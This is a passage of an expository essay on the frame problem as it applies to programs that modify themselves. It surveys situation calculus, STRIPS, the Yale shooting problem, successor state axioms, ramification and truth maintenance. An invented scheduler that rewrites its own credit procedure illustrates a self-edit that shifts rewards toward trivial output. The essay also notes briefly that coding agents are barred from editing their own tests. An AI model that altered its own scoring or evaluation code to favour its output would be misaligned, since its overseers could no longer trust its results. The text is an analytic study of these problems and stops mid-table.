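# The frame problem for programs that modify themselves

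## What a program must foresee when it changes itself

The frame problem, studied in artificial intelligence and philosophy, is how an agent can know what its action will change and what will stay the same. Nearly everything stays the same, and the difficulty is knowing this without checking each item. McCarthy and Hayes (1969) named the problem in *Some Philosophical Problems from the Standpoint of Artificial Intelligence*, with examples of people looking up telephone numbers and walking from place to place. But a program can also act on itself by rewriting one of its own procedures, in which case the things that change or stay the same are its own parts.

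From the 1970s to the 1990s, researchers built symbolic programs (programs that work on explicit rules and expressions) that could rewrite some of their own rules. None of them kept improving without limit. One of several explanations is that these programs had no good way to predict the effects of their own changes. Judging this explanation requires separating the different ways a program can fail at prediction.

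### Dennett's robots

The philosopher Daniel Dennett, in *Cognitive Wheels*, an essay from 1987, tells a story about three robots, each of which fails differently.

R1 learns that its spare battery is in a locked room with a time bomb. The battery is on a wagon. R1 works out that the action PULLOUT (Wagon, Room, t) will bring the battery out of the room, and it does this before the bomb goes off. But the bomb is on the wagon too. R1 had that fact in its memory but did not draw the obvious conclusion that pulling out the wagon would also pull out the bomb.

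The designers then build R1D1, which deduces the side effects of its plans as well as their intended effects. R1D1 proves that pulling the wagon out of the room won't change the colour of the walls. The bomb explodes just after it starts to prove that the wheels will turn more times than the wagon has wheels. Its deductions are all correct, but it has no way to make the ones about the bomb before the ones about the walls.

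The designers then add a method for tagging implications as relevant or irrelevant, and install it in R2D1. This robot sits outside the room and does nothing. When the designers shout at it to act, it answers that it is acting, by ignoring thousands of implications and putting each one on a list as soon as it finds it irrelevant. The bomb goes off. R2D1 must derive and judge each implication before listing it, so ignoring implications takes at least as much work as considering them took R1D1.

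Dennett imagines that R1D1 knows the exact probability of every effect of its action, such as 0.7864 that the wheels will make a noise and 0.997 that the bomb will stay on the wagon. R1D1 would still have to pick out the effect that matters, the one involving the bomb, from all the irrelevant ones. Dennett concludes that the frame problem is not just the problem of induction (how past experience justifies expectations about the future), since a robot's expectations could all be correct and it could still fail to find the one it needs in time. This matters even more for programs that modify themselves, because a program can have nearly perfect information about its own code.

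The *logical frame problem* is how to state in logic what an action does not change without listing every non-effect. A separate problem, the *relevance problem*, is how to find the consequences that matter without examining all of them. R1D1 and R2D1 fail at the relevance problem. A neater notation for non-effects would not have helped them, because they would still have spent their time on irrelevant details such as the walls. R1's mistake is closer to the logical problem. It comes from the crudest solution to that problem, which is to assume that an action changes only what its description mentions.

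Writers do not always distinguish the logical frame problem from the wider, philosophical one. Hayes called the broader difficulty "the whole pudding", and Dennett deliberately used the name "frame problem" for it. The wider problem is roughly how a creature with a great many beliefs keeps them accurate as it acts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Frame Problem* describes the logical problem as more or less solved, but treats the wider one as still a threat to the view that the mind works by inference over stored sentences.

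### Programs that change themselves

In Dennett's story, the designers redesign their robot after each explosion. A program that changes itself has to do this redesigning as well as the robot's task.

In *self-modification*, a program changes its own rules, procedures, interpreter or weights. The interpreter is the program that executes the other program's instructions, and weights are the numbers that training adjusts in a neural network. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of language models that act on their own outputs, mentions that programmers long used code that alters its own instructions as an alternative to ordinary branching. The survey also repeats the standard complaint that such code makes programs less predictable, which makes errors harder to find and weakens security.

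A *reflective program* has a representation of itself that it can inspect and change, and the changes alter how it runs. This definition follows Pattie Maes's 1987 conference paper, *Concepts and Experiments in Computational Reflection*. Maes requires a causal connection between the representation and the thing it represents, so that a change in either brings a matching change in the other. She illustrates this with a program that steers a robot arm. If somebody pushes the arm, the stored position changes, and if a computation changes the stored position, the arm moves. In a reflective program, the thing represented is the program itself.

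Most of the reflective languages that Maes surveyed get this causal connection easily, because each has an interpreter, written in the language itself, that both describes how programs run and runs them. The description can't go out of date because the system runs programs with it. Maes points out that the same code therefore has to be easy to reason about and fast to execute, and these requirements often conflict. She concludes from the causal connection that a reflective system always has an accurate representation of itself.

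That guarantee covers only the program's present code. A program can hold a perfect copy of its own code and still have nothing that predicts what will happen once it deletes line 40, which puts it in the same position as R1D1 with the exact probabilities.

*Reflective bootstrapping* is repeated self-modification in which each improvement makes further improvements easier to find. This requires changes to the part of the program that finds improvements. A program might speed up its own sorting routine a hundred times and be no better at finding the next speed-up. *Agentic Large Language Models* sketches how a language model could do this. The model writes code that improves prompts, runs that code on a problem, looks at the result, and then writes an improvement to the improver. The approach is attractive because it is open-ended, with no fixed algorithm setting its limits, but the survey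 raises stability as a concern. A bad change to the improver affects every later change, not just the output of one routine.

The kind of property the program is trying to predict also matters. Suppose a chess program edits one line of its own code to raise its search depth from six moves to eight.

- *Text properties* are facts about the code as written. One character is now different, and all the others are the same.
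- *Behaviour properties* are facts about what the code does when it runs. The program will look further ahead and use more time and memory, and it may choose different moves.
- *Performance properties* are facts about how well the behaviour serves a goal in the world. Whether the program will win more games depends on its opponents and on the clock, and the code contains no facts about the opponents.

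The frame problem is easy to solve for a program's text, and every text editor does so. But unchanged text is weak evidence that behaviour is unchanged, and even weaker evidence that performance is. If one procedure passes its output to another, editing the first can change what the second does, even though the second's code stays the same.

*Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (2016), a theoretical paper, defines self-modification in terms of behaviour. An agent follows a policy, a function from everything it has done and observed so far to its next action, and the paper's examples of self-modification all end in a change to the agent's future policy. In one, a humanoid robot plugs itself into a terminal to patch its code. In another, a Mars rover runs into a rock and damages its computer, which changes its policy without editing its files. The paper also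 treats a new version of the source code as bringing a different policy with it. This is slightly too general, since renaming a variable gives a new version of the code with the same policy. But the paper is right to emphasise behaviour, because that is what affects the agent and everyone around it.

### What the 1969 paper had to say about programs

In the paper where they named the frame problem, McCarthy and Hayes also wrote about programs that change. They wanted a "reasoning program" that decides what to do by proving, in a formal language, that a certain strategy will reach its goal. Its memory would include sentences describing what each of its own subroutines does. They also wanted it to learn from its mistakes by accepting sentences saying that a different action would have succeeded, and concluding "so I should alter my procedures". They don't go on to discuss how the alteration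 might affect the cases that the old procedures got right.

Later in the paper, McCarthy and Hayes observe that a program can easily be much better at introspection than a person. It can inspect its entire memory, both program and data, and can even simulate "(slowly)" what it would do with given initial data.

A program can answer questions about its own text by inspecting its memory. It can answer questions about its behaviour by simulation, but only for the inputs it simulates, and each new case takes more time. A program that checked an edit by simulating the edited version on every possible input would fail as Dennett's robot R1D1 did, because it would still be working out consequences when it needed to act. To predict its performance, the program must also simulate the part of the world it works in.

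They then list three things it could mean to say that a program can achieve a goal:

1. A subprogram exists that would achieve the goal, and there is room for it in memory. The program need not have any information about this subprogram.
2. Such a subprogram exists, and the information in memory implies that it would work, by a proof that the program is capable of checking.
3. The program's ordinary problem-solving procedure will find the subprogram if it ever takes on the goal.

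The list is about goals in general, but it fits self-improvement well if the goal is a better way of doing what the program already does. Almost any program that somebody has written surely has a better version that would fit in memory. Far fewer programs can check a proof that the better version is better, and fewer still would find that version by their normal methods. A program can therefore be improvable in the weakest of these senses for as long as it runs without ever improving.

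McCarthy and Hayes name the frame problem in the next section of the paper, where they stop discussing programs and return to people and telephones. They discuss self-modifying programs and the frame problem within a page of each other but don't connect the two.

They came closest when they criticized other people's work. In the late 1950s Friedberg had tried to evolve programs by random mutation. His system generated 64-instruction programs for a very simple simulated computer, ran them on tasks such as computing the AND of two bits, and made instructions from successful programs more likely to appear again. It learned some extremely simple tasks, but took about a thousand times longer than chance would have.

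What McCarthy and Hayes objected to was the form in which the system made its changes. A change in behaviour that somebody wants, they noted, is often not a small change in machine code. Their example is a reasoning program that learns a new fact. In English the change is one sentence, but no small change to the machine code has the same effect. So a process that moves through the space of programs by small steps in the text will find many of the useful changes in behaviour a long way off. (They had another worry about evolving intelligence through mutated programs, which was that it "would seem to be a dangerous procedure", because a program whose designer did not understand its intelligence might get out of control.)

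The mismatch works in the other direction too. Delete one minus sign, and a program that avoids losses may start to seek them.

People who design self-modifying programs still prefer small edits. *Evaluation-Free Recursive Self-Improvement for Coding Agents* (2026) reproduces the instructions its agents receive, which tell each agent to make exactly one focused change in its behaviour and to touch "the smallest coherent set of runtime components" needed to complete the new mechanism. The word "coherent" allows for the difficulty that McCarthy and Hayes saw in Friedberg's work, since one change in behaviour may need edits in several places. The same instructions forbid the agent to touch the tests or the evaluation code. Schmidhuber's *Goedel Machines* describes a theoretical program that rewrites itself only after it has proved the rewrite useful. Schmidhuber similarly favours limited rewrites,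 which he expects will often be easier to prove useful than total ones. This preference is sensible, since a small edit at least gives a reader fewer places to start looking, but the size of an edit does not limit its effects.

The other case is the General Problem Solver (GPS), which Allen Newell and Herbert Simon worked on for years. It represented a problem as the task of turning one symbolic expression into another with a fixed set of transformation rules. McCarthy and Hayes report that improving GPS was also studied as a task for GPS itself, but they believed that the researchers had eventually abandoned this work.

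The 1969 account gives no reason why the attempt to have GPS improve itself stalled. Its general criticism of GPS is that some problems were so awkward to represent in the program's format that it could solve only small examples. If improving GPS was one of those problems, the attempt may have failed before any side effects could matter. The account is too short to settle this, but it is a reason not to assume that every self-improving program that stalled did so because it couldn't foresee the effects of its changes.

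### The scheduler

A small invented program, the scheduler, makes these distinctions easier to follow. It runs heuristics, which are rules of thumb for finding things worth recording, and stores what they write. It has five procedures.

| Procedure | What it does |
|---|---|
| PICK | chooses which heuristic to run |
| RUN | runs the chosen heuristic |
| CREDIT | adds points to a heuristic's score after a run |
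| STORE | saves the entries that the heuristic wrote |
| EDIT | replaces any of the five procedures, itself included |

The scheduler has two heuristics. Heuristic A has a score of 50 and writes one useful entry per run. Heuristic B has a score of 45 and writes five trivial entries per run. PICK runs both on the first cycle and whichever has the higher score on each later cycle. The scheduler's owner judges which entries are useful and which are trivial, and none of the five procedures tests for either.

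The scheduler is a reflective program because it stores its procedures in a form that EDIT can read and replace, and then runs whatever EDIT puts there. EDIT can also replace itself, so bootstrapping is at least possible. The scheduler may rewrite any of its procedures, including the one that hands out its points, whereas the coding agents of 2026 may not alter the code that evaluates them.

Suppose EDIT proposes a change to CREDIT. CREDIT currently gives a heuristic 10 points for each run that writes at least one entry. Under the new rule, it would give 10 points for each entry. The change looks like a modest refinement that gives more points for more output.

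The change alters a line or two of CREDIT and leaves the text of PICK, RUN, STORE and EDIT as it was. The scheduler contains no description of how the change will affect what PICK chooses or how many useful entries the owner ends up with. EDIT would have to compute these effects beforehand, or else make the change and observe the results.

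## Stating in logic what an action leaves unchanged

To evaluate an edit before making it, a program needs a way to write down what the edit will do. McCarthy and Hayes proposed the *situation calculus*, a notation for the effects of actions in general, and most later work on the logical frame problem uses some version of it.

### Situations, fluents and results

McCarthy and Hayes define a *situation* as the complete state of the universe at an instant. Nobody could describe one in full, so they use the situation calculus to state a few facts about a situation and derive others from them. The calculus also covers situations that never come about. In their example, a Mr Smith can work out enough about the situation that would arise if he sold his car to somebody who has offered $250 for it to decide not to sell.

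A *fluent* is a property that can change from one situation to the next. Formally, it is a function that takes a situation and returns a value, so raining(x, s) is true if it is raining at place x in situation s. The expression result(p, σ, s) stands for the situation that results when person p carries out action σ in situation s. An *effect axiom* uses fluents and this expression to state what an action brings about. For instance, if p is at a safe and has a key that fits it, the safe is open in the situation that results when p opens it with the key.

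McCarthy and Hayes ran into trouble when they tried to chain two actions together. In their example, one person, p, wants to talk to another, q, and plans to look up q's telephone number and dial it. The premises seem to be enough to show that the plan works. At the start, p has a phone book and a telephone, and q is at home and listed in the book. If p looks up a listed number, p then knows it. If p has a telephone and dials the number of somebody who is at home, the two are then in conversation.

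But the conclusion that p and q will talk does not follow. The premises place q at home in the first situation, but p dials in the second, after looking up the number. The premises don't rule out that looking up a number sends q out of the house or makes p's telephone disappear. McCarthy and Hayes repaired the proof by extending the premise about looking up numbers to state that q stays in the same place and p keeps whatever p had. They admitted that these additions were "quite ad hoc".

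A *frame axiom* is a statement that a given action leaves a given fluent unchanged. McCarthy and Hayes calculated that n actions and m fluents might require mn frame axioms. Every action changes something, so the actual number is usually lower, but only a little, because most actions leave most fluents unchanged.

Five actions in the scheduler each replace one procedure, and five fluents each record one procedure's text, which gives 25 pairs of an action and a fluent. In five pairs, the action changes the fluent. For example, replacing CREDIT changes the text of CREDIT. The other 20 pairs are non-effects. For example, replacing CREDIT leaves the text of STORE unchanged. A program with 200 procedures would have 39,800 non-effects.

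### Two remedies from 1969

McCarthy and Hayes took their first remedy from programming. They suggested declaring that certain fluents belong to a "frame" and then describing each action by the fluents it changes, with the others presumed unchanged. The model for this was the assignment statement in ALGOL, a programming language of the time. When a program executes x := 5, the variable x takes the value 5 and every other variable keeps the value it had. The programmer doesn't have to add this, because it is part of what assignment means. A walk to place y then becomes location(p) := y. (They also had a version for the case where something stops p from getting there, in which p's location stays the same.)

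The remedy treats the world as if it were a computer's memory. A self-modifying program's text actually is in memory, so replacing CREDIT is an assignment to the piece of memory that holds it. The frame rule, which computer scientists use in proofs about programs, also relies on the fact that an assignment leaves the rest of memory unchanged.

McCarthy and Hayes immediately saw a weakness in this approach, which is that components of a situation that change independently in some circumstances depend on each other in others. In Dennett's story, the locations of the wagon and the bomb are independent until somebody puts the bomb on the wagon. After that, an assignment that moves only the wagon gives the wrong location for the bomb. McCarthy and Hayes thought that ALGOL's way of grouping variables into blocks might help, but they did not pursue the idea.

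Their other remedy addressed a different difficulty with the telephone, which was that they could always think of one more reason why the call might fail. The page with q's number might be missing, p might be blind, or the telephone company might have printed the wrong number. They proposed saying that dialling *normally* leads to a conversation, and drawing that conclusion unless something known contradicts it, so that they would not have to exclude every such case. They expected the same device to handle many of the cases where things stay the same, but warned that these ideas were very tentative and might prove useless.

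### STRIPS

Within two years, Fikes and Nilsson (1971) put the assignment idea into practice in STRIPS (the Stanford Research Institute Problem Solver), a planning program for a robot that moved boxes between rooms. STRIPS represented the world as a set of logical formulas, and each action as a precondition and two lists. The *delete list* contains the formulas that may no longer be true after the action, and the *add list* contains the ones that have become true.

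For pushing object k from place m to place n, the description is short:

- Precondition: the robot is at m, and k is at m.
- Delete: the robot is at m; k is at m.
- Add: the robot is at n; k is at n.

STRIPS carries over every formula that the action does not delete. Later writers gave the name *STRIPS assumption* to the rule that an action changes only what its lists mention. STRIPS needs no frame axioms because it leaves the formulas about the walls in memory instead of proving that the walls are still standing.

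This also saved storage. STRIPS had to track many possible futures at once, and copying hundreds of formulas for each would have been impractical. So it kept all the formulas in one place and defined each future by two short lists of differences from the starting point. Fikes and Nilsson stated that this relies on most formulas staying true, which they thought was certainly the case for rooms, doors and boxes.

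Before STRIPS, a planner by Cordell Green used theorem proving for everything, including the search for a plan. According to Fikes and Nilsson, the frame problem kept it from solving any nontrivial problem. It failed on a task in which the robot has to gather three boxes in one place, which STRIPS solved easily. STRIPS still used a theorem prover, but only to answer questions about a single situation, such as whether an action's precondition holds.

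Somebody has to write the lists correctly. If an item is missing from an action's delete list, the program keeps treating something false as true. Fikes and Nilsson ran into a version of this problem with derived formulas. STRIPS might derive from the positions of two boxes that they are next to each other, and store that conclusion. Moving one box then makes the conclusion false, although the action's lists never mention it. They had STRIPS store each derived formula with the basic formulas it rests on, and check that those were still present before using it.

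They also hoped that STRIPS would one day define new actions for itself by joining old ones into longer sequences. This would have been a modest kind of self-modification, and the lists suit it well because the combined effects of a sequence follow from the lists of its steps. But the lists contain nothing about whether a larger stock of actions would help or hinder the program's own search for plans, which would have been a performance property.

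Planning research built on the STRIPS representation for many years, as Fikes and Nilsson noted in a later retrospective. Logicians were less satisfied, because STRIPS depended on an assumption that was written into its code rather than stated in its formulas. They wanted a statement in logic implying, for example, that the walls are still standing after an action.

### Circumscription and the Yale shooting problem

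Researchers wanted to state the *commonsense law of inertia* in logic. *Logic programming solution to the frame problem* (Lifschitz, 2012) describes this law as the principle that whatever we know about the state of affairs before an action "can be presumed, by default, to hold after the action as well."

Classical logic cannot express a presumption of this kind because it is *monotonic*, which means that adding a premise never removes a conclusion. But presumptions have exceptions nobody has thought of yet. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of moving an object, which leaves its colour alone unless somebody moves it into a pot of paint. A sensible reasoner who learns about the paint withdraws the conclusion that the colour stays the same. Logics that allow this are *nonmonotonic*, and researchers developed several around 1980. Reiter (1978), in *On Reasoning by Default*,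 already listed a "frame default" among the kinds of default reasoning in use.

McCarthy's nonmonotonic method was *circumscription*. It starts from the rule that a fact which holds before an event also holds afterwards, unless the fact is abnormal with respect to that event. It then assumes that nothing is abnormal unless the axioms require it to be. More exactly, a *model* is a way things could be that makes all the axioms true, and a model is *minimal* if no other model's abnormalities are a proper subset of its own. The conclusions that follow by circumscription are those that are true in every minimal model.

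By early 1985 this seemed to have worked. In *Reaction to Dennett's 1982 Cognitive Wheels*, a note on an early version of the robot essay, McCarthy (1985) agreed with Drew McDermott of Yale that work on nonmonotonic reasoning had "essentially solved" the frame problem. That October, a Yale research report by Steve Hanks and McDermott showed that the solution did not work.

The example in that report became the *Yale shooting problem*. Hanks and McDermott (1986), in *Default Reasoning, Nonmonotonic Logics, and the Frame Problem*, gave a short account of it, and a longer article followed in 1987. A person is alive. Somebody loads a gun, waits for a while and then shoots the person. There are four axioms:

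1. The person is alive at the start.
2. After a loading, the gun is loaded.
3. If the gun is loaded when somebody shoots, the person is dead afterwards, and being alive is abnormal with respect to that shooting.
4. Facts persist through events unless they are abnormal with respect to them.

The expected story is a minimal model. The gun stays loaded during the wait, and the shot kills the person. The only abnormality is that being alive does not persist through the shooting.

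In a second minimal model, the gun becomes unloaded during the wait for no reason, so the shot does nothing and the person lives. This model also has just one abnormality, the gun's failure to stay loaded during the wait. Neither model's abnormalities are a subset of the other's, so circumscription gives no reason to prefer the first. It implies only that the person is either alive or dead at the end.

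Hanks and McDermott explained how each story arises. A reasoner who works forward in time, assuming at each step that things are normal, arrives at the death. One who works backward first assumes that being alive persists through the shot, and then has to infer that the gun was not loaded. Circumscription allows both stories because it ignores the order in which abnormalities occur. Hanks and McDermott showed that the same failure occurs in Reiter's default logic and in the nonmonotonic logic McDermott had helped create.

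The same problem arises for the scheduler if installing the new CREDIT is the loading, an idle moment is the wait, and the first cycle, after which heuristic A should lose its lead, is the shot. Minimizing abnormality allows a sequence of events in which CREDIT's text reverts to the old version during the idle moment and A keeps its lead. A program that planned this way could not conclude that its own edit would last. It could check by reading its memory, but only after the idle moment.

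Yoav Shoham soon proposed a repair, which was to prefer the stories in which abnormalities happen as late as possible, and Vladimir Lifschitz extended circumscription so that it could express such a preference. Hanks and McDermott objected that delaying change as long as possible is not always right. If several years passed between the loading and the shot, it would be reasonable to think that the gun was no longer loaded. Their deeper objection was that the right answer now came from the added preference. Circumscription was supposed to be a general method that gave the right answers without special help, but here somebody had to know the right answer first and then adjust the method to produce it. This objection seems right about circumscription as it stood in 1986. McDermott (1987), who had been an enthusiastic advocate of writing common sense down in logic, reported "with special pain"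 that he had reached mostly negative conclusions about the whole project.

### Successor state axioms

The solution that many textbooks now teach returned to classical logic. Its central idea is to list the causes of each change and deduce from them what an action leaves unchanged.

Schubert (1990), in *Monotonic Solution of the Frame Problem in the Situation Calculus*, imagines a room where the only possible agents are a man, a robot and a cat, and the man does nothing but walk from one place to another. A frame axiom about walking and colour could be used to show that his walk didn't change the colour of the furniture. Schubert instead used an *explanation closure* axiom, which lists the possible explanations for a kind of change. For colour, the axiom might be that an object changes colour only if somebody paints or dyes it. If nobody in the room painted or dyed anything, the colours stayed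 the same. This one axiom replaces separate frame axioms for walking, carrying, sitting and every other action that doesn't affect colour.

Reiter (1991), in *The frame problem in the situation calculus*, made this systematic. His *successor state axioms* give, for each fluent, the exact conditions under which it is true after any action. In the usual notation do(a, s) is the situation that results from action a in situation s, and the general pattern is:

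F is true in do(a, s) ↔ a makes F true ∨ [F is true in s ∧ a does not make F false]

The symbol ↔ means "exactly when", ∨ means "or", ∧ means "and" and ¬ means "not". To fill in the pattern, one collects all the effect axioms that mention the fluent and assumes that they cover every way the fluent can change. Schubert's later paper *Explanation Closure, Action Closure* describes Reiter's method as covering the cases where this assumption holds.

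The pattern solves the Yale shooting problem. Loading is the only action that affects whether the gun is loaded, so the axiom is that the gun is loaded after an action exactly when the action was loading it or it was already loaded. The gun is loaded before the wait, so it is still loaded afterwards and the shot is fatal. An outcome in which the gun becomes unloaded during the wait contradicts the axiom.

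For the scheduler, let replace(p, t) be the action of giving procedure p the new text t, and let Text(p, t, s) mean that p has text t in situation s. There are two effect axioms. After replace(p, t), procedure p has text t, and it no longer has any different text. Assuming that nothing else alters a procedure's text, the successor state axiom is:

Text(p, t, do(a, s)) ↔ a = replace(p, t) ∨ [Text(p, t, s) ∧ ¬∃t′(a = replace(p, t′) ∧ t′ ≠ t)]

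In words, p has text t after an action exactly when the action gave it that text, or when p had that text already and the action did not replace it with a different one. (The symbol ∃ means "there is".)

Suppose that EDIT replaces CREDIT. The action did not replace STORE, so the bracketed part of the axiom applies and STORE keeps its text. The same argument works for PICK, RUN and EDIT. This also requires assuming that replacing CREDIT and replacing STORE are different actions, and likewise for the rest.

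This one axiom covers all 25 pairs, including the 20 non-effects. A single frame axiom with variables could also cover the 20, by stating that replacing any procedure leaves every other procedure's text unchanged. But if the designer gives the scheduler three new kinds of action, such as printing a report, sorting its entries and pausing, the frame axioms for text need three additions, while the successor state axiom stays the same.

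The assumption of completeness is also the axiom's weakness. Adding an action that restores all five procedures from a backup makes the axiom false, so somebody has to rewrite it. A program that can edit its own editor may make the axiom false on its own. Suppose EDIT replaces itself with a version that tidies the layout of all five procedures whenever it changes one. The action replace(CREDIT, t) now alters the text of STORE too, so the old axiom gives the wrong answer. The designer can avoid this by describing the actions at a level that EDIT cannot alter, such as the computer's basic instruction for writing to memory. At that level the axiom holds whatever EDIT does to itself, provided nothing outside the program writes to the same memory.

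### The verdict, and what the name covers

In the Stanford Encyclopedia entry, Murray Shanahan describes the logical problem as more or less solved, citing his own 1997 book and a 2015 article by Lifschitz. He sets a high standard for a full solution, which has to handle simultaneous actions, uncertain outcomes, continuous change and *ramifications*, the indirect effects that follow from an action's direct effect together with other facts.

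Reiter himself made a narrower claim in his 1991 chapter, whose subtitle calls the method "a simple solution (sometimes)". In its basic form, the method applies to actions with definite outcomes and no ramifications. Brachman and Levesque (2005) note in their teaching slides that the basic situation calculus also cannot represent how long an action takes, simultaneous actions, or hidden actions by somebody else. These limits matter little in the scheduler, because EDIT replaces one procedure at a time and nothing else writes to the code.

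Researchers also repaired the nonmonotonic approach. Baral and Gelfond (2005) report that logic programming gives a simple solution for a broad class of domains, without unwanted stories like the one about the gun. It uses *negation as failure*, which treats a statement as false if the program fails to prove it. So we can now state the law of inertia in a workable form with or without defaults, which is good support for the verdict.

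Even a short statement of what an action leaves unchanged can be slow to use. *From Situation Calculus to Fluent Calculus* (Thielscher, 1999) distinguishes the representational frame problem, which successor state axioms solve, from an inferential one. If EDIT changes CREDIT a thousand times, a proof that STORE is unchanged has to apply the axiom once for each edit. Thielscher's fluent calculus instead relates the whole state before an action to the whole state after it, so the unaffected facts carry over together. A program that needs only its present text can do without either method, because the unchanged text is still in its memory.

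How much the verdict covers also depends on what people mean by "the frame problem". In his 1985 note, McCarthy proposed keeping that name for the narrow problem and inventing a more descriptive one for the general problem of expressing what follows from actions and events. He liked McDermott's suggestion, "the prediction problem". The new name would have prevented a good deal of confusion, but it did not catch on. Logicians have solved the narrow problem of how to say briefly that most things stay the same, once somebody has supplied an action's effects. A reader who sees that the frame problem is solved may wrongly think that somebody has also found out how to predict those effects.

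### Why the axiom does not extend to behaviour

The effects on a program's text are trivial to list, because replacing a procedure is the only way to change that procedure's text.

The same kind of axiom for a behaviour property of the scheduler, such as whether heuristic A will be ahead after the first cycle, needs a list of the replacements that make the property true and the ones that make it false. The list can't include replacing PICK, since PICK only reads the scores, but it has to include replacing CREDIT for some new texts and some scores. In the first cycle, the new per-entry rule takes A from 50 to 60 and B from 45 to 95. If B had started with 5 points, it would have reached only 55, and the same edit would have left A in front.

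The list must also include replacing RUN. Suppose a new version of RUN stops each heuristic after its first entry. The old CREDIT gave a run 10 points however many entries it wrote, so the scores would not change. With the new CREDIT, B earns 10 points instead of 50, and A stays ahead. Because the effect of changing RUN depends on which CREDIT is installed, nobody can list the causes one procedure at a time. Each item has to mention the other procedures and the scores, and there is no limit to the texts that EDIT might write.

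We can still write a correct axiom: A will be ahead exactly when running the five current texts from the current scores puts it ahead. This has the right logical form, but unlike the axiom for text, it requires us to simulate the program or prove something about the texts themselves.

The new CREDIT also made a heuristic's score depend on how many entries the heuristic wrote. McCarthy and Hayes had warned that components can be independent in some circumstances and dependent in others. A program that edits itself can make its own components dependent on each other when they were previously independent.

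## Indirect effects and records of what depends on what

Successor state axioms work if someone has listed every way an action can change a fluent, but many changes are indirect and easy to leave out. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a robot that takes a teacup out of a cupboard. The description of the action includes the cup's new location, but if there was a spoon in the cup, the spoon has moved too. A robot that updates only what the description includes will still record the spoon as being in the cupboard. Dennett's robot R1 made the same mistake about the bomb on the wagon.

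The *ramification problem* is how to work out an action's indirect effects without writing them all into the action's description. Writing them in is feasible for a cup and a spoon, but *Ramification and Causality* (Thielscher, 1997) gives an example where the number of laws grows exponentially. One switch belongs to n circuits, each of which also has its own second switch and bulb. What happens to each bulb depends on that circuit's second switch, so a full description of toggling the shared switch needs a separate law for every combination of switch positions. That makes 2ⁿ⁺¹ laws, or 2,048 for ten circuits. In the worst case, adding one new dependency means rewriting all of them.

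### Which fact gives way

The obvious alternative is to state the dependency once, as a general fact, and let the program derive the consequences. A *state constraint* is a formula that is true in every possible state of the world, such as "if the spoon is in the cup, they are in the same place". In *Reasoning about action. I* (1988), Ginsberg and Smith proposed such a method for domains too complex for anyone to anticipate every situation. Their program adds an action's direct effects to its description of the world, then keeps as many of the old facts as the constraints allow.

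However, there is often more than one way to satisfy a constraint. Winslett (1988) adapted an example in which Aunt Agatha's living room has two ventilation ducts in the floor. An object standing on a duct blocks it, and the room becomes stuffy if both ducts are blocked. Suppose a bird cage stands on one duct and somebody puts the television on the other. We would expect the room to become stuffy, but the constraint is also satisfied if the bird cage moves off its duct by itself and the air stays fresh. Each outcome gives up an old fact that the other keeps, so the rule about keeping as many facts as possible allows both. Circumscription had the same problem in the gun example.

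Thielscher's simplest example shows where the ambiguity comes from. A bulb is on exactly when two switches are both closed:

sw1 ∧ sw2 ↔ light

Suppose a circuit has two switches and a bulb, with the constraint that if both switches are closed, the bulb is on. The first switch is open, the second is closed and the bulb is off. When somebody closes the first switch, the constraint can be satisfied if the bulb comes on or if the second switch jumps open, and each outcome changes just one further fact. The constraint is logically equivalent to the statement that if the first switch is closed and the bulb is off, the second switch is open. Anybody who sees a closed first switch and a dark bulb can use this second version to conclude that the second switch is open, but it is a bad guide to what closing the first switch will do.

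In 1995 two papers proposed adding the missing direction. Fangzhen Lin, in *Embracing Causality in Specifying the Indirect Effects of Actions*, extended the situation calculus with Caused(p, v, s), which means that something causes fluent p to have the value v in situation s. This separates "the light is on" from "something causes the light to be on". A rule can then state that two closed switches cause the light to be on, without implying that a dark bulb causes a switch to open.

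McCain and Turner, in *A Causal Theory of Ramifications and Qualifications*, replaced state constraints with causal laws, which they treated as inference rules that work only from premises to conclusion. They accept a candidate for the next state only if every fact in it is a direct effect of the action, was already true, or follows from such facts by a causal law. In the circuit, the lit bulb passes this test because it follows from the two closed switches. The open second switch fails because it wasn't open before, nobody opened it, and no causal law implies that it is open.

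Thielscher's own method applies rules such as "sw1 causes light if sw2" one at a time, keeping a list of the effects so far alongside the current state. Closing the first switch puts sw1 on the list. With sw1 on the list, the second switch closed and the light still off, the rule applies, which turns the light on and adds it to the list. The process continues until the state satisfies the constraints.

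The list matters because the state alone may not determine what happens next. Thielscher imagines two switches joined by a spring so that they can't both stay closed. Whichever switch is closed second, the resulting state is briefly the same, with both closed, but the switch that should then spring open is the one that was closed first.

Causal rules solve the problem of which fact gives way, but somebody has to supply the direction of influence. Thielscher describes a procedure that generates the rules automatically from the constraints, but it requires as input a list of which fluents can influence which others. For the circuit, the list must specify that the switches can influence the bulb but not each other.

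### The CREDIT edit in numbers

The scheduler has indirect effects of the same kind. When EDIT changes CREDIT to give 10 points per entry instead of 10 per run, the change favours B's five trivial entries over A's one useful entry.

| | Old CREDIT | New CREDIT |
|---|---|---|
| A's score after cycle 1 | 60 | 60 |
| B's score after cycle 1 | 55 | 95 |
| Heuristic that runs in cycle 2 | A | B |
| A's score after cycle 10 | 150 | 60 |
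| B's score after cycle 10 | 55 | 545 |
| Useful entries after 10 cycles | 10 | 1 |
| Trivial entries after 10 cycles | 5 | 50 |

From cycle 2, only the leader runs and gains points, so whichever heuristic is ahead after cycle 1 stays ahead. That is A under the old rule and B under the new one, so changing the rule stops A from running after cycle 1.

PICK's text is unchanged and it still takes the higher of two scores, but it now chooses B because CREDIT gives it different scores. The owner wanted useful entries and now gets one instead of ten.

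We could write this as a chain of causal rules. The new CREDIT causes B to have 95 points, if B started with 45 and writes five entries. B's lead causes PICK to choose B, if PICK has its present text. Thielscher suggests that one step should cover only what happens until somebody could act again. EDIT could act between cycles, so some of these are delayed effects rather than ramifications. The distinction makes little difference here, because EDIT has to predict the whole chain before it makes the change.

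Nobody has given the scheduler these rules. It would need either a record of its reasoning about itself or a way to find the dependencies in its code.

### Truth maintenance

In 1979 Jon Doyle described the *truth maintenance system*, a component that stores a program's reasons for its beliefs and uses them to keep the beliefs up to date. Another component, the inference engine, draws the conclusions. The truth maintenance system stores each belief as a *node* with one or more *justifications*.

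A justification has an in-list and an out-list. It is valid if the program currently believes everything on the in-list and nothing on the out-list. A node is labeled IN if it has at least one valid justification and OUT otherwise. OUT means only that the program has no current reason to believe the node's statement, which is weaker than believing that it is false.

Suppose that the scheduler has such a system, and that before the edit it worked out what its next cycle would bring:

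| Node | Belief | Justification |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | CREDIT gives 10 points per run | premise |
| 2 | A will have 60 points after cycle 1 | node 1 and A's starting score |
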